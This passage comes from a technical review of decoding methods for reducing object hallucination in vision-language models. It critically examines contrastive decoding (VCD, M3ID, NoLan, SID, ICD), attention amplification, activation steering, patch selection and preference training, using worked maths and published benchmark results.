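Now suppose a table does have a fork on it but no cup, only a small sugar bowl that looks like one. The text already predicts "fork", so noise lowers its logit only from 3.0 to 2.8. "Cup" has a logit of 2.6 with the photograph, but noise hides the sugar bowl and lowers it to 1.0. The new scores are

$$s(\text{fork}) = 2 \times 3.0 - 2.8 = 3.2 \qquad s(\text{cup}) = 2 \times 2.6 - 1.0 = 4.2$$

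The probability of "fork" falls from 60% to 27%, and the model names a cup that isn't there. The plausibility constraint does not exclude "cup", because its original probability was about two thirds that of "fork".

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONCOR*, state the general condition. Let $\Delta$ be a word's logit with the photograph minus its logit in the second run. The lead of the true word over a false one then changes by

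$$\alpha\,(\Delta_{\text{true}} - \Delta_{\text{false}})$$

so the true word gains only if its own gap is larger. In the first example, the lead of "dog" is $-0.2 + 1.3\alpha$, which becomes positive once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.15. In the second, the lead of "fork" is $0.4 - 1.4\alpha$, which becomes negative once $\alpha$ exceeds 0.29. A value of 0.2 would get both words right, but the safe range differs from word to word, and nothing in the two runs shows where it lies.

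The subtraction favours words that depend on the image, whether or not they are true. A model can easily predict the word "fork" without the image even when a fork is visible, and something in the picture can lead it to mention a cup that isn't there. Errors like the cup may be common, since masking parts of the image often removed false objects from LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions in an experiment by Wang, Yang and colleagues.

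Chen and colleagues measured how often the condition holds, using 2,000 photographs with five possible objects each. They compared the average gap of the true options with that of the false ones, before applying any plausibility constraint. VCD moved the scores in the right direction on 41.6% of questions with one true option for LLaVA-1.5-7B, 60.8% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and 33.9% for InstructBLIP-7B. The prompt lists all five objects, which may raise the scores of the false ones in the noisy run, so results for captions could differ. Still, these results cast doubt on the assumption that noise reliably isolates the prior.

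### What the subtraction computes

The mathematics is clearest if the second run has no image at all. Let $x$ now include the words written so far. Logits and log-probabilities differ only by a constant within each run, so the new probabilities are

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p(y \mid v, x) \left[\frac{p(y \mid v, x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

The logarithm of the ratio in brackets is the pointwise mutual information between the word and the image, given the text. It is positive if the image makes the word more likely and negative if the image makes it less likely. If we use the noisy run in place of the text-only one, "dog" has a probability of 45% with the photograph and 18% without it, a ratio of about 2.5. For "frisbee" the probabilities are 55% and 82%, a ratio of about 0.67. Multiplying each original probability by its ratio and rescaling the results gives the same 75% and 25%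 as before.

This form also shows why predictable objects are at a disadvantage, even when they are in the image. A probability can't exceed 1, so a word's pointwise mutual information can't exceed $-\log p(y \mid x)$. If the text alone gives a word a probability of 80%, the image can add at most 0.22 to its score for each unit of $\alpha$, however clearly it shows the object. If the text gives the word 1%, the image can add up to 4.6.

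In *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024) describe this problem in their own no-image method. When a picture shows a dog on a leash with a man beside it, the method may omit the man, because the leash already implies someone is holding it. They compare this to a finding that people asked to list ten things in an image often left out the most obvious objects.

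Image generators use a similar formula, called classifier-free guidance, to strengthen the influence of the user's description on the picture. Such a generator turns noise into a picture by repeatedly predicting which noise to remove. It makes each prediction once with the description and once without it, then moves the prediction further in the direction the description changed it. As Leng and colleagues point out, visual contrastive decoding uses the same weights, $1+\alpha$ and $-\alpha$. It uses them to strengthen the influence of a picture on text.

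### Removing the image

Favero and colleagues call their method M3ID, short for Multi-Modal Mutual-Information Decoding. They assume that a model's log-probabilities with the image, $\ell_v$, are a mixture of well-grounded ones, $\ell^*$, and those from the text alone, $\ell_0$. If $g$ is the share of the well-grounded part, then

$$\ell_v = g\,\ell^* + (1-g)\,\ell_0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ell^* = \ell_v + \frac{1-g}{g}\,(\ell_v - \ell_0)$$

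The second equation is the contrastive formula with $\alpha = (1-g)/g$, so the default of $\alpha = 1$ amounts to assuming that the normal output is half grounded and half prior. If the true share of the prior is smaller, the subtraction removes too much.

M3ID lets $g$ shrink as the caption grows, because Favero and colleagues found that outputs with and without the image became more similar at later positions in LLaVA's captions. They set $g = e^{-\lambda t}$ at position $t$, so the weight is

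$$\alpha_t = e^{\lambda t} - 1$$

With $\lambda = 0.02$, the best setting reported for LLaVA-7B, the weight is 0.22 at the 10th token, about 1 at the 35th and 6.4 at the 100th. M3ID skips the correction whenever the top word's probability is above a threshold (30% in this setting) to protect words that need no image, such as "of". When the weight grew faster, the captions left out more objects. With $\lambda = 0.1$, LLaVA-7B mentioned 45.5% of the labelled objects, compared with 53.5% with ordinary decoding.

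Ren and colleagues also remove the image in NoLan, but they set the weight according to how much the two runs differ. The simple version keeps $\alpha$ at 1. In the adaptive version, NoLan-Plus, it is

$$\alpha = 0.8\left(\tanh\frac{1}{D} + 1\right) \qquad D = \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_m \,\|\, p_u) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_u \,\|\, p_m)}{2}$$

where $p_m$ comes from image and text and $p_u$ from text alone. The tanh function rises from 0 towards 1 as its input grows, so $\alpha$ lies between 0.8 and 1.6 and is highest when the runs are most alike. The reasoning is that LLaVA-1.5-7B's two outputs were closer together when it answered wrongly.

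In practice the weight may vary little. The published divergences for LLaVA-1.5-7B average 0.89 for correct answers and 0.37 for wrong ones. In the formula, these averages give weights of 1.45 and 1.59, a difference of 10%. A high weight also has little effect when the runs nearly agree, because it multiplies the small gap between them. NoLan has no plausibility constraint, and Ren and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting probabilities this way can occasionally amplify unsuitable words.

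A run without an image may also be a poor measure of the prior. Lee, Tsai and Chiu (2024), in *Delve into Visual Contrastive Decoding for Hallucination Mitigation of Large Vision-Language Models*, found that removing the image made the outputs of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5 noisier and less predictable than other changes did. A newer model that has learned to report a missing image will favour the opening words of a refusal when run without one, so its scores for "fork" and "cup" may reveal little about how it would continue a caption.

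### Changing part of the input

Other methods keep some of the image in the second run. *SID*, from *Self-Introspective Decoding* (2024), gives the first layers all the image tokens, then keeps only the small share that receive the least attention. This is meant to produce hallucinations that fit both the scene and the text, which a run with no image tokens does less well. According to *CRoPS* (2026), SID uses a constant $\alpha$, unlike M3ID. SID's weak point is how it selects tokens, because attention is an unreliable guide to what a token contributes. The remaining tokens may still carry information about the cup, in which case the subtraction would lower the score of a true word.

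In *Mask What Matters*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2026) try to remove the objects themselves. They use DINO, a vision encoder trained without labels, whose attention tends to fall on objects. They rank the parts of the image by this attention, cover the highest-ranked 80% of the image area with the image's average colour, and then apply the VCD formula with its plausibility constraint. A word that remains likely after masking probably came from the text or the background. But DINO does not receive the user's question, and in cluttered scenes the mask can cover too much or too little. Masking also does not solve the sugar-bowl problem, because covering the bowl would lower the score of "cup" just as noise did.

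Lee and colleagues tested two further changes to the image. One shrinks it by a factor of 32 and enlarges it again, which removes detail and affected the models' uncertainty much as noise did. The other uses an image editor to insert the object in question. If the user asks about a fork, the second run uses the same image with a fork added. When the original has no fork, this run should favour "yes" more strongly than the first, so the subtraction lowers the score for "yes". When the original already has one, the two runs should give largely the same result. This contrast targets the question more directly, but it depends on the editor and requires knowing which object to insert. No single change worked best in every test. Editing gave InstructBLIP its largest gains on POPE and MME but barely helped LLaVA-1.5 on POPE.

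The instructions can change instead of the image. In Instruction Contrastive Decoding (ICD), Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models with Instruction Contrastive Decoding*, keep the photograph and put a misleading role before the request, such as "You are a confused object detector". This made InstructBLIP hallucinate more, and ICD subtracts the resulting logits:

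$$s(y) = \operatorname{logit}(y \mid v, x) - \lambda \operatorname{logit}(y \mid v, x')$$

Here $x'$ is the altered request and $\lambda$ is 1 by default. The score has no factor of $1+\alpha$, so it is just the difference between the two runs, and only the plausibility constraint prevents unlikely words from being chosen.

Both runs use the same photograph, so ICD measures the effect of the misleading role, not that of the image. In InstructBLIP, the aligning network receives the request while it selects visual features, so the role can degrade the image tokens. LLaVA-1.5 computes its image tokens without the request, so the role can only affect how the language model uses them. On CONCOR questions with one true option, ICD moved the scores in the right direction in 93.6% of cases for LLaVA-1.5-7B but in only 5.6% for InstructBLIP-13B, although ICD was designed around InstructBLIP. With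 several true options, the figure for InstructBLIP-13B was 86%, so the direction of the correction depends on the form of the question as well as on the model.

### The cost of the second run

All these methods compute a second set of logits for every token, which roughly doubles the computation needed to generate text. Favero and colleagues suggest processing both runs together as a batch, which saves time but takes more memory. SID's second run should take less computation than a full one because most of its layers process fewer image tokens. Object masking adds one pass through DINO per image, and the mask can be reused for every token and every later question about that image. A yes/no answer needs only one extra run of the model, while a 200-token caption needs 200 extra steps. The methods also require the scores of all plausible tokens from both runs, which developers of closed models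 often don't provide.

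## Does contrastive decoding reduce hallucination?

The published gains look substantial. Leng and colleagues reported that VCD raised F1 on POPE by up to 7.4 points, which matches the rise from 74.8 to 82.2 for Qwen-VL-7B, an open model from 2023. Ren and colleagues reported that NoLan raised accuracy by up to 6.45 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 7.21 for Qwen-VL-7B. All three results are for POPE's "popular" questions about GQA images and use direct sampling as the baseline.

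Direct sampling picks each word at random in proportion to its probability, whereas greedy decoding always picks the most probable word. If a model correctly gives "no" a probability of 70%, sampling still produces a wrong "yes" 30% of the time, and greedy decoding never does. A method can therefore beat sampling just by making the choice less random, without using the image any better. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (Yin, Si and Wang, 2025) raises this objection and one other, that contrastive decoding mainly makes models answer "yes" more often.

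### Less random answers

In Yin and colleagues' tests of LLaVA-1.5-7B, switching from sampling to greedy decoding alone raised accuracy by about 3.5 points on POPE's MSCOCO questions and by 5.6 to 6.7 points on GQA. On the perception part of MME, adding VCD to sampling raised the score from 1,282 to 1,362, but greedy decoding without VCD scored 1,475.

One of the two ways VCD makes sampling less random is its plausibility constraint, which removes any word less than a tenth as probable as the top word. When asked whether a picture showed a cell phone, LLaVA-1.5-7B assigned a probability of 91.2% to "no", the correct answer, and 8.8% to "yes". The cut-off was 9.1%, so the constraint removed "yes" and made "no" certain.

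The other is the factor $1+\alpha$, which widens the gaps between logits even when the second run favours no word. In that case

$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p(y)^{1+\alpha}$$

This is the same as sampling at a temperature of $1/(1+\alpha)$, where temperature is a number that divides all logits before the model turns them into probabilities. With $\alpha = 1$ the temperature is one half, which alone would cut the probability of "yes" in the cell phone example from 8.8% to 0.9%. Greedy decoding would still give the same answer, because multiplying all logits by the same positive number doesn't change which word has the highest logit. Any gain from sharpening therefore disappears when both methods decode greedily.

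The second explanation applies to NoLan, but the first does not because NoLan has no plausibility constraint. The published precision and recall for LLaVA-1.5-7B imply that it answered "yes" to 48% of POPE questions when given only the text. On average, the subtracted text-only run therefore favours neither answer, which is close to the uninformative case, although it may favour one for particular objects. If that run's distribution is flat, the weights in NoLan-Plus are equivalent to a temperature between 0.38 and 0.56. On LLaVA-Bench, a set of open-ended questions, NoLan-Plus reduced the entropy of LLaVA-1.5's output from 4.19 to 0.79.

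Ren and colleagues don't report results for greedy decoding, but Yin and colleagues do for LLaVA-1.5-7B on the same nine parts of POPE, and the two papers' sampling scores differ by at most 1.3 points. NoLan-Plus had its largest gain over sampling for this model on the popular GQA questions, where it scored 84.6%, compared with 84.0% for greedy decoding. Across the nine parts, NoLan-Plus ranged from 0.9 points below greedy decoding to 0.8 above it, and the average difference was 0.1. Its whole gain over sampling for LLaVA-1.5-7B could therefore come from making the answers less random.

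Yin and colleagues also tested the plausibility constraint alone, by sampling on GQA without any subtraction. They report a gain of about 2.5% in the text, but their table shows 1.2 to 1.6 points, compared with 1.3 to 2.8 for full VCD. VCD scored higher than the constraint alone in every comparison for LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Qwen-VL-7B, often by only 0.1 points. The constraint therefore accounts for about 70% of VCD's average gain, less than the "nearly all" they claim. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it closed between a fifth and a half of the gap between sampling and greedy decoding, because it can remove the second answer only when the model gives the first a probability above 91%. Sharpening by a factor of $1+\alpha$ may explain the rest of VCD's gain, but SID has the same factor and mostly scored no better than the constraint alone.

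Even the advantage over sampling is unreliable. For Qwen-VL-7B on popular GQA questions, VCD raised accuracy by 5.8 points in Ren and colleagues' table and by 1.4 in Yin and colleagues'. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared VCD with sampling and with beam search, which keeps several candidate outputs and returns the most probable one. Beam search should give the same one-word answers as greedy decoding. The table shows accuracy on random, popular and adversarial MSCOCO questions.

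| Model | Sampling, % | VCD, % | Beam search, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82.9 / 80.9 / 77.5 | 81.8 / 81.7 / 77.3 | 86.7 / 85.3 / 83.6 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 80.6 / 74.6 / 72.1 | 79.3 / 72.6 / 72.0 | 89.3 / 84.3 / 81.9 |
| Shikra-7B | 85.5 / 83.7 / 80.4 | 82.0 / 80.9 / 76.6 | 87.1 / 84.1 / 81.7 |

VCD beat sampling in one of nine cases and beam search in none. It also did worse than sampling on MMHal-Bench, which uses a language model to score answers to 96 open-ended questions. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 1.54 to 1.33, and the share of its answers with a hallucination rose from 75% to 83%, a difference of only about eight answers.

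### More false "yes" answers

VCD still changes POPE scores when both methods decode greedily, so it does more than sharpen the output distribution. On a balanced test, accuracy $A$ and the share of "yes" answers $Y$, both in percent, determine the two error rates. The model answers "yes" for $A + Y - 50$ percent of the present objects and $Y - A + 50$ percent of the absent ones. The next table applies these formulas to Yin and colleagues' greedy results for LLaVA-1.5-7B.

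| Questions and run | Accuracy, % | "Yes", % | Present objects affirmed, % | Absent objects affirmed, % | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO random, normal | 87.1 | 39.2 | 76.3 | 2.1 | 2.75 |
| MSCOCO random, VCD | 88.6 | 46.4 | 85.0 | 7.8 | 2.46 |
| MSCOCO random, noisy image only | 76.7 | 28.2 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 2.29 |
| GQA adversarial, normal | 80.9 | 54.0 | 84.9 | 23.1 | 1.77 |
| GQA adversarial, VCD | 78.0 | 63.3 | 91.3 | 35.3 | 1.74 |
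| GQA adversarial, noisy image only | 71.5 | 41.3 | 62.8 | 19.8 | 1.18 |

The last column is a measure from signal detection theory,

$$d' = z(\text{present affirmed}) - z(\text{absent affirmed})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. It rises when a model separates present from absent objects better. Under the theory's usual assumptions, it stays the same when the model only becomes readier to say "yes".

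VCD raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on the MSCOCO questions and lowered it on the GQA questions, but on both it made the model say "yes" to a larger share of absent objects. On MSCOCO, that share nearly quadrupled. Accuracy still rose there because the model had been answering "no" too often, and more of the extra "yes" answers were right than wrong. On GQA, the model already leaned towards "yes". The $d'$ values provide no evidence that VCD made the model better at telling present objects from absent ones. Across the nine combinations of three models and three question types on MSCOCO, VCD increased accuracy in seven and raised the rate of false "yes" answers in all nine, by 1 to 12 points.

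The rows for the noisy image show why the shift occurred. VCD is based on the assumption that noise brings out hallucinations, which the subtraction then removes. In these runs, noise made the model miss objects that were present and affirm slightly fewer absent ones than with the clear image. The noisy-image scores therefore leaned towards "no", and subtracting them pushed the answer towards "yes". In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, LLaVA-1.5-7B wrongly counted four uncut fruits in an image. It counted three, two and none after 100, 300 and 500 steps of noise, yet VCD still returned four. Noise may act differently in captioning, where Leng and colleagues found that it led models to mention more absent objects.

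Yin and colleagues built two controls that only favour "yes" answers. One adds "Answer Yes if possible" to the prompt, and the other switches the answer to "yes" whenever the probabilities of "yes" and "no" are close. With greedy decoding on MSCOCO, the second control beat VCD in all nine combinations of model and question type. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it raised accuracy on random questions from 87.1% to 89.6%. On adversarial GQA questions, it lowered accuracy from 80.9% to 76.4%, a larger loss than VCD's. VCD and a control can reach the same score in different ways, so the error rates are the stronger evidence.

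Bendre, Gupta and colleagues (2026) tested the mechanism more directly in *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs*. On 9,000 MSCOCO questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B gave 3,453 correct "yes" answers and about 260 hallucinated ones. A useful correction should push the hallucinated answers further from "yes" than the correct ones. The AUC for this was 0.52 for VCD, 0.64 for ICD and 0.69 for SID, where 0.5 is chance. VCD moved 96.5% of the hallucinated answers further towards "yes". SID also pushed most hallucinations towards "yes", though less strongly than correct answers, so its higher AUC did not help much.

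Bendre and colleagues then replaced the correction with a single constant for all 9,000 questions. The best constant gave 86.9% accuracy, above all three contrastive methods and greedy decoding, which scored 85.5%. They chose it by trying values on the benchmark itself, which gave it an advantage, but it contains no information about any particular image.

### Captions

The bias towards "yes" doesn't affect captions, so a real benefit from contrastive decoding might show up there. Bendre and colleagues generated captions for 500 MSCOCO images with LLaVA-1.5-7B and two models from 2025. Each cell gives CHAIR<sub>s</sub> and CHAIR<sub>i</sub> in percent.

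| Model | Greedy | Sampling | Sampling with the constraint alone | VCD | SID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 50.0 / 13.9 | 57.4 / 17.3 | 53.4 / 16.3 | 57.2 / 17.4 | 51.8 / 15.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22.8 / 7.3 | 31.2 / 10.4 | 23.5 / 7.5 | 28.8 / 8.9 | 29.6 / 9.9 |
| InternVL3-8B | 29.4 / 8.1 | 33.5 / 9.1 | 29.7 / 8.4 | 33.5 / 9.5 | 33.2 / 9.3 |

Greedy decoding had the lowest hallucination rates for every model. VCD, which includes the plausibility constraint, did worse than the constraint alone in all three models, so the subtraction seems to have undone some of the constraint's benefit. With 500 images, a difference of three or four points in one model could be due to chance, but the direction was the same in all three. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, replacing VCD's correction with random numbers of similar size lowered CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 57.2% to 51.4%.

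Bendre and colleagues also report that VCD raised the scores of hallucinated object words more often than it lowered them. In InternVL3-8B, it raised the scores of 68% of hallucinated object words and 55% of real ones. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the count includes only words the model wrote, and raising a word's score made the model more likely to write it.

The best caption result for VCD comes from Zhao and colleagues, where it reduced LLaVA-1.5-7B's CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 58.3% with sampling to 51.6%. The captions became slightly longer and mentioned slightly more of the objects present, so the reduction did not come from saying less. VCD's rate was also lower than beam search's (56.2%), but its captions covered fewer of the objects present (70.9% compared with 76.4%). In Shikra-7B, CHAIR<sub>s</sub> fell from 59.0% to 50.0%, but coverage also fell, from 75.7% to 67.6%,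 and the captions were 6% shorter. In InstructBLIP-7B, VCD raised CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 51.0% to 57.7%.

The LLaVA result passes a check on caption length, but other studies have not reproduced it. Bendre and colleagues found almost no difference between VCD and sampling for the same model. Yin and colleagues found that, with greedy decoding, VCD increased CHAIR<sub>s</sub> from 21.6% to 25.4%, but they did not say which of their models produced the captions.

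Matching captions for length may not be enough for a fair comparison. In their *CONCOR* study, Chen and colleagues found that five contrastive methods all made sampled captions more descriptive, with more adjectives, numerals and spatial terms. They then had a model continue captions from either a neutral opening or one with extra descriptive words but no extra objects. At equal length, the descriptive opening raised the share of continuations with a false object from 20.0% to 31.7%, while CHAIR<sub>i</sub> barely changed. A decoding method can therefore alter the hallucination rate by changing a caption's style, even before it corrects or introduces any object word.

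### Later methods and newer models

One reply to these criticisms is that noise was a poor choice of contrast and that a better second run might work. The object masking that Chen and colleagues proposed in *Mask What Matters* beat VCD on POPE by 1.9 to 2.7 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B and by 1.3 to 1.5 for Qwen-VL-7B. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, it gained 4.5 to 4.9 points over regular decoding, which the paper defines as sampling. But in Yin and colleagues' results for the same model, averaged over POPE's three image collections, greedy decoding gained 4.4 to 5.0 points over sampling without a second run. The absolute scores are not comparable because the masking study corrected some of POPE's labels, but the similar gains suggest that masking helps little beyond making answers less random.

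*CONCOR* finds a more promising pattern with AvisC, a contrastive method that alters the image tokens according to attention. AvisC raised the share of present objects that the model affirmed from 74.4% to 76.0% and lowered the share of absent objects it affirmed from 8.1% to 7.0%. In the same test, VCD raised both shares and left accuracy at 83.1%. AvisC therefore passes the check on "yes" rates that VCD fails. However, if the baseline answers were sampled, reduced randomness could produce the same pattern. Switching from sampling to greedy decoding also improves both rates in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and by more than AvisC does.

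Ren and colleagues also tested NoLan on newer models. The error rates below are calculated from the precision and recall they reported on random MSCOCO questions. The rate before each arrow is for sampling, and the rate after it is for NoLan-Plus.

| Model | Accuracy, % | Present objects affirmed, % | Absent objects affirmed, % | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 71.3 → 77.7 | 61.0 → 74.3 | 18.5 → 19.0 | 1.18 → 1.53 |
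| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.3 → 89.8 | 77.3 → 81.8 | 2.7 → 2.2 | 2.67 → 2.92 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 87.3 → 90.7 | 81.9 → 87.2 | 7.3 → 5.9 | 2.36 → 2.70 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 83.7 → 88.6 | 67.9 → 83.7 | 0.5 → 6.4 | 3.02 → 2.50 |

With NoLan-Plus, Qwen2.5-VL-7B gained 4.9 points of accuracy, but its false "yes" rate rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, so the method failed to reduce object hallucination in that model. In Qwen2-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the false "yes" and false "no" rates both fell. A shift towards "yes" cannot explain that gain, but sharpening of the output distribution still could. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, switching from sampling to greedy decoding raises $d'$ from about 2.1 to 2.75, a larger increase than NoLan-Plus achieved in any of these four models. Newer models may already put more probability on their top answer and so gain less from greedy decoding, but testing this would require a greedy baseline for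 the same models.

NoLan's result on MMHal-Bench is harder to attribute to sharpening. With NoLan-Plus, LLaVA-1.5's score rose from 1.55 to 2.29, and the share of answers containing a hallucination fell from 76% to 68%. In Zhao and colleagues' test of LLaVA-1.5-7B, beam search scored 1.49, slightly below sampling, so less random decoding did not help on this benchmark. But that fall in hallucination amounts to about eight of 96 answers, and Zhao and colleagues warn that the judge may favour shorter, more cautious answers.

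*Energy-Guided Decoding for Object Hallucination Mitigation* (2025), a later paper that proposes a different decoding method, adopts the stricter comparisons. It uses greedy decoding as its baseline and reports how far the share of "yes" answers is from balanced. VCD's gains on POPE do not hold up under both checks, since a greedy baseline removes the benefit of less random answers and the remaining gain comes with more false "yes" answers. The improvements that hold up under a check on "yes" rates, AvisC's and NoLan's in two Qwen models, still need to be compared with greedy decoding. On captions from the two 2025 models, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B, greedy decoding did better than VCD and SID without needing a second run.

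## What other methods strengthen the influence of the image?

Contrastive decoding adjusts the output scores after the network has processed the image. Other methods change the attention weights, the activations, the image tokens or the model's weights. Some leave the model unchanged and use another system to check its caption.

### Amplifying attention

An early method, PAI, comes from Liu, Zheng and Chen (2024), in *Paying More Attention to Image*. They removed the photograph, kept only the words that had preceded a false object, and found that models often produced the same false object again. PAI raises the raw attention score $z_j$ of each image token before the attention head converts the scores into weights:

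$$z_j \leftarrow z_j + \alpha\,|z_j|$$

It also subtracts the logits of a text-only run, with a weight of only 0.1. The results for LLaVA-1.5 depend heavily on $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | CHAIR<sub>s</sub>, % | CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, % | F1 for objects, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| No PAI | 46.2 | 13.8 | 75.9 |
| 0.4 | 42.4 | 12.4 | 76.9 |
| 0.5 | 24.6 | 6.8 | 74.7 |
| 0.6 | 7.8 | 4.8 | 62.6 |

At 0.6, the responses mentioned almost no false objects but also left out many real ones. If precision is 100 minus CHAIR<sub>i</sub>, the F1 scores imply that recall fell from about 68% to 47%. At 0.7, the responses became so unbalanced that the researchers stopped the experiment. For MiniGPT-4, which has only 32 image tokens, F1 had already fallen at 0.4.

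Yin, Si and Wang (2025) propose a gentler method, VAF, in *ClearSight*. It acts only in the middle layers, where they found that image information most affects the answer, and only in the half of each layer's heads that attend most to the image. It multiplies the attention scores of image tokens by 1.15 and those of the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of the input) by 0.9. The published formula lacks PAI's absolute value, so an image patch with a negative score would lose attention.

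With greedy decoding, VAF raised accuracy on adversarial POPE questions from 77.6% to 80.1% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, from 77.8% to 80.7% for LLaVA-1.5-13B and from 77.2% to 80.4% for Qwen-VL-7B. Judging from the F1 scores, false "yes" answers fell by about 6 to 7 points in each model, while correct "yes" answers fell only slightly. This pattern is better than VCD's, but the baseline is a concern because the same three researchers' study of contrastive decoding reported 80.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B on adversarial GQA questions with plain greedy decoding. The 77.6% is an average over three image collections, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they differ by more than VAF's gain.

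VAF had little effect on caption quality. On NoCaps, which scores captions by their similarity to human ones, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 78.8 with VAF, 78.7 without it and 65.7 with VCD. Performance on POPE declined when VAF raised the image scores by more than a quarter.

Both methods leave the vision encoder's output unchanged and alter how the model weighs it against the text, so they can't help if the image itself is misleading. Suppose a head gives a raw score of 3 to the text, 2 to a shadow that resembles a fork, and 1 to the cup. The attention weights are 67%, 24% and 9%. PAI with $\alpha = 0.5$ raises the two image scores to 3 and 1.5, and the weights become 45%, 45% and 10%. The image gets 55% of the attention instead of 33%, but nearly all of the increase goes to the shadow.

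A correctly recognised object can also lead a model to hallucinate related ones. Lee and Song (2025), in *Retrieval Visual Contrastive Decoding to Mitigate Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models*, showed LLaVA-1.5 a picture of a single fork. The model ranked "fork" first, but its next candidates included "knife", "spoon" and "table". More attention to a real fork could therefore make an absent knife more likely. *Modality Bias in LVLMs* (2025) reports that models hallucinate when they focus too much on either the image or the text, and proposes balancing the two instead of always amplifying the image.

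### Steering the activations

In their ten-model study, Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also tried to make models report the colour in the picture. They averaged the activations for 200 recoloured pictures, such as a blue banana, subtracted the average for the ordinary versions, and added the resulting direction at every position in one layer. Adding it only at the last position had no effect.

A second version used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large set. The researchers strengthened the 50 features that most distinguished recoloured pictures and weakened the 50 that most distinguished ordinary ones. They tested both versions on 293 other recoloured pictures. The counts show how many answers each version corrected and how many it made wrong.

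| Model | Accuracy before, % | Single direction, % | Corrected / spoiled | Sparse autoencoder, % | Corrected / spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 86.0 | 87.4 | 6 / 2 | 88.1 | 6 / 0 |
| InternVL2-8B | 83.6 | 87.0 | 16 / 6 | 87.4 | 14 / 3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 88.4 | 91.8 | 11 / 1 | 90.4 | 8 / 2 |

The largest gain, 3.8 points, reflects a net improvement on 11 pictures. The table gives the best result from five layers for each model, which overstates the benefit if the researchers chose the layer using the same pictures. In InternVL2-8B, steering worked best in layer 3 and gained at most 0.3 points near the layer where the visible colour overtakes the stored one, possibly because steering at that depth is too late to change the outcome.

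It is also unclear what the direction represents. Averaging over many objects and colours should remove specific colours such as blue and leave whatever recoloured pictures have in common, perhaps a signal that something looks unusual. Adding that signal could discourage the model from giving the usual colour. Every test picture had an unusual colour, so this bias would raise the score even if the model made no better use of the image. Testing the model on ordinary yellow bananas would help to distinguish between these explanations. The experiment shows that steering can shift the balance between image and prior, but not that it makes the model more sensitive to the image. It also did not test whether models report absent objects.

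### Looking again at part of the image

If the image tokens contain too little detail about a small cup, the model needs better input. SECOND, a method by Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *SECOND*, first shows the model a very small version of the image and then adds patches from larger versions where attention was highest. For LLaVA-NeXT, the four versions are 84, 168, 336 and 672 pixels wide. The share of patches it adds at each stage is

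$$p = \frac{e^{\lambda H} - 1}{e^{\lambda} - 1}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the attention over the image, a measure of how widely it is spread. With the recommended $\lambda = 1$, an entropy of 0.5 selects 38% of the patches and an entropy of 0.9 selects 85%. A model that has not settled on any region therefore receives more detail. SECOND then applies contrastive decoding, using the coarser stages in place of VCD's noisy image.

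Park and colleagues also report results without the contrastive step, which isolate the effect of selecting patches. They tested four models (LLaVA-NeXT with each of two 7B language models, LLaVA-OneVision-0.5B, and Yi-VL-6B) on POPE's popular questions about three image collections. Selection alone raised accuracy in seven of the twelve cases and lowered it in five, with changes between −0.8 and +1.6 points. Choosing the patches by attention also made little difference. LLaVA-NeXT had an F1 of 87.5% with selection and 87.1% with every patch at all four sizes.

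The contrastive step produced larger gains, but partly by increasing the number of "yes" answers. For LLaVA-NeXT with the Vicuna language model, accuracy on MSCOCO rose from 87.7% to 88.6% with selection and to 89.7% with both steps. The recall figures imply that selection reduced false "yes" answers from 3.4% to 2.9%, but adding the contrastive step raised them to 5.7%.

Selection changes what the model encodes, so it has an advantage over amplified attention when a cue is ambiguous. A closer view might reveal that the supposed fork is a shadow, whereas extra attention to the same blurred patch adds no detail. But selection relies on attention to find the right region, and an absent object has no such region. Park and colleagues acknowledge that SECOND can fail when attention is poorly calibrated.

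### Training on grounded and hallucinated answers

Preference optimisation changes the model's weights. In its most common form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example has an input $x$ (the image and the request), a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. For the dining table, these could be two captions that differ only in whether they mention a cup or a fork. The loss is

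$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the original, $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ a constant, often 0.1. The loss falls when the preferred caption becomes more likely relative to the rejected one, for whatever reason. A model can achieve that by looking more carefully, or by learning that captions with forks tend to lose.

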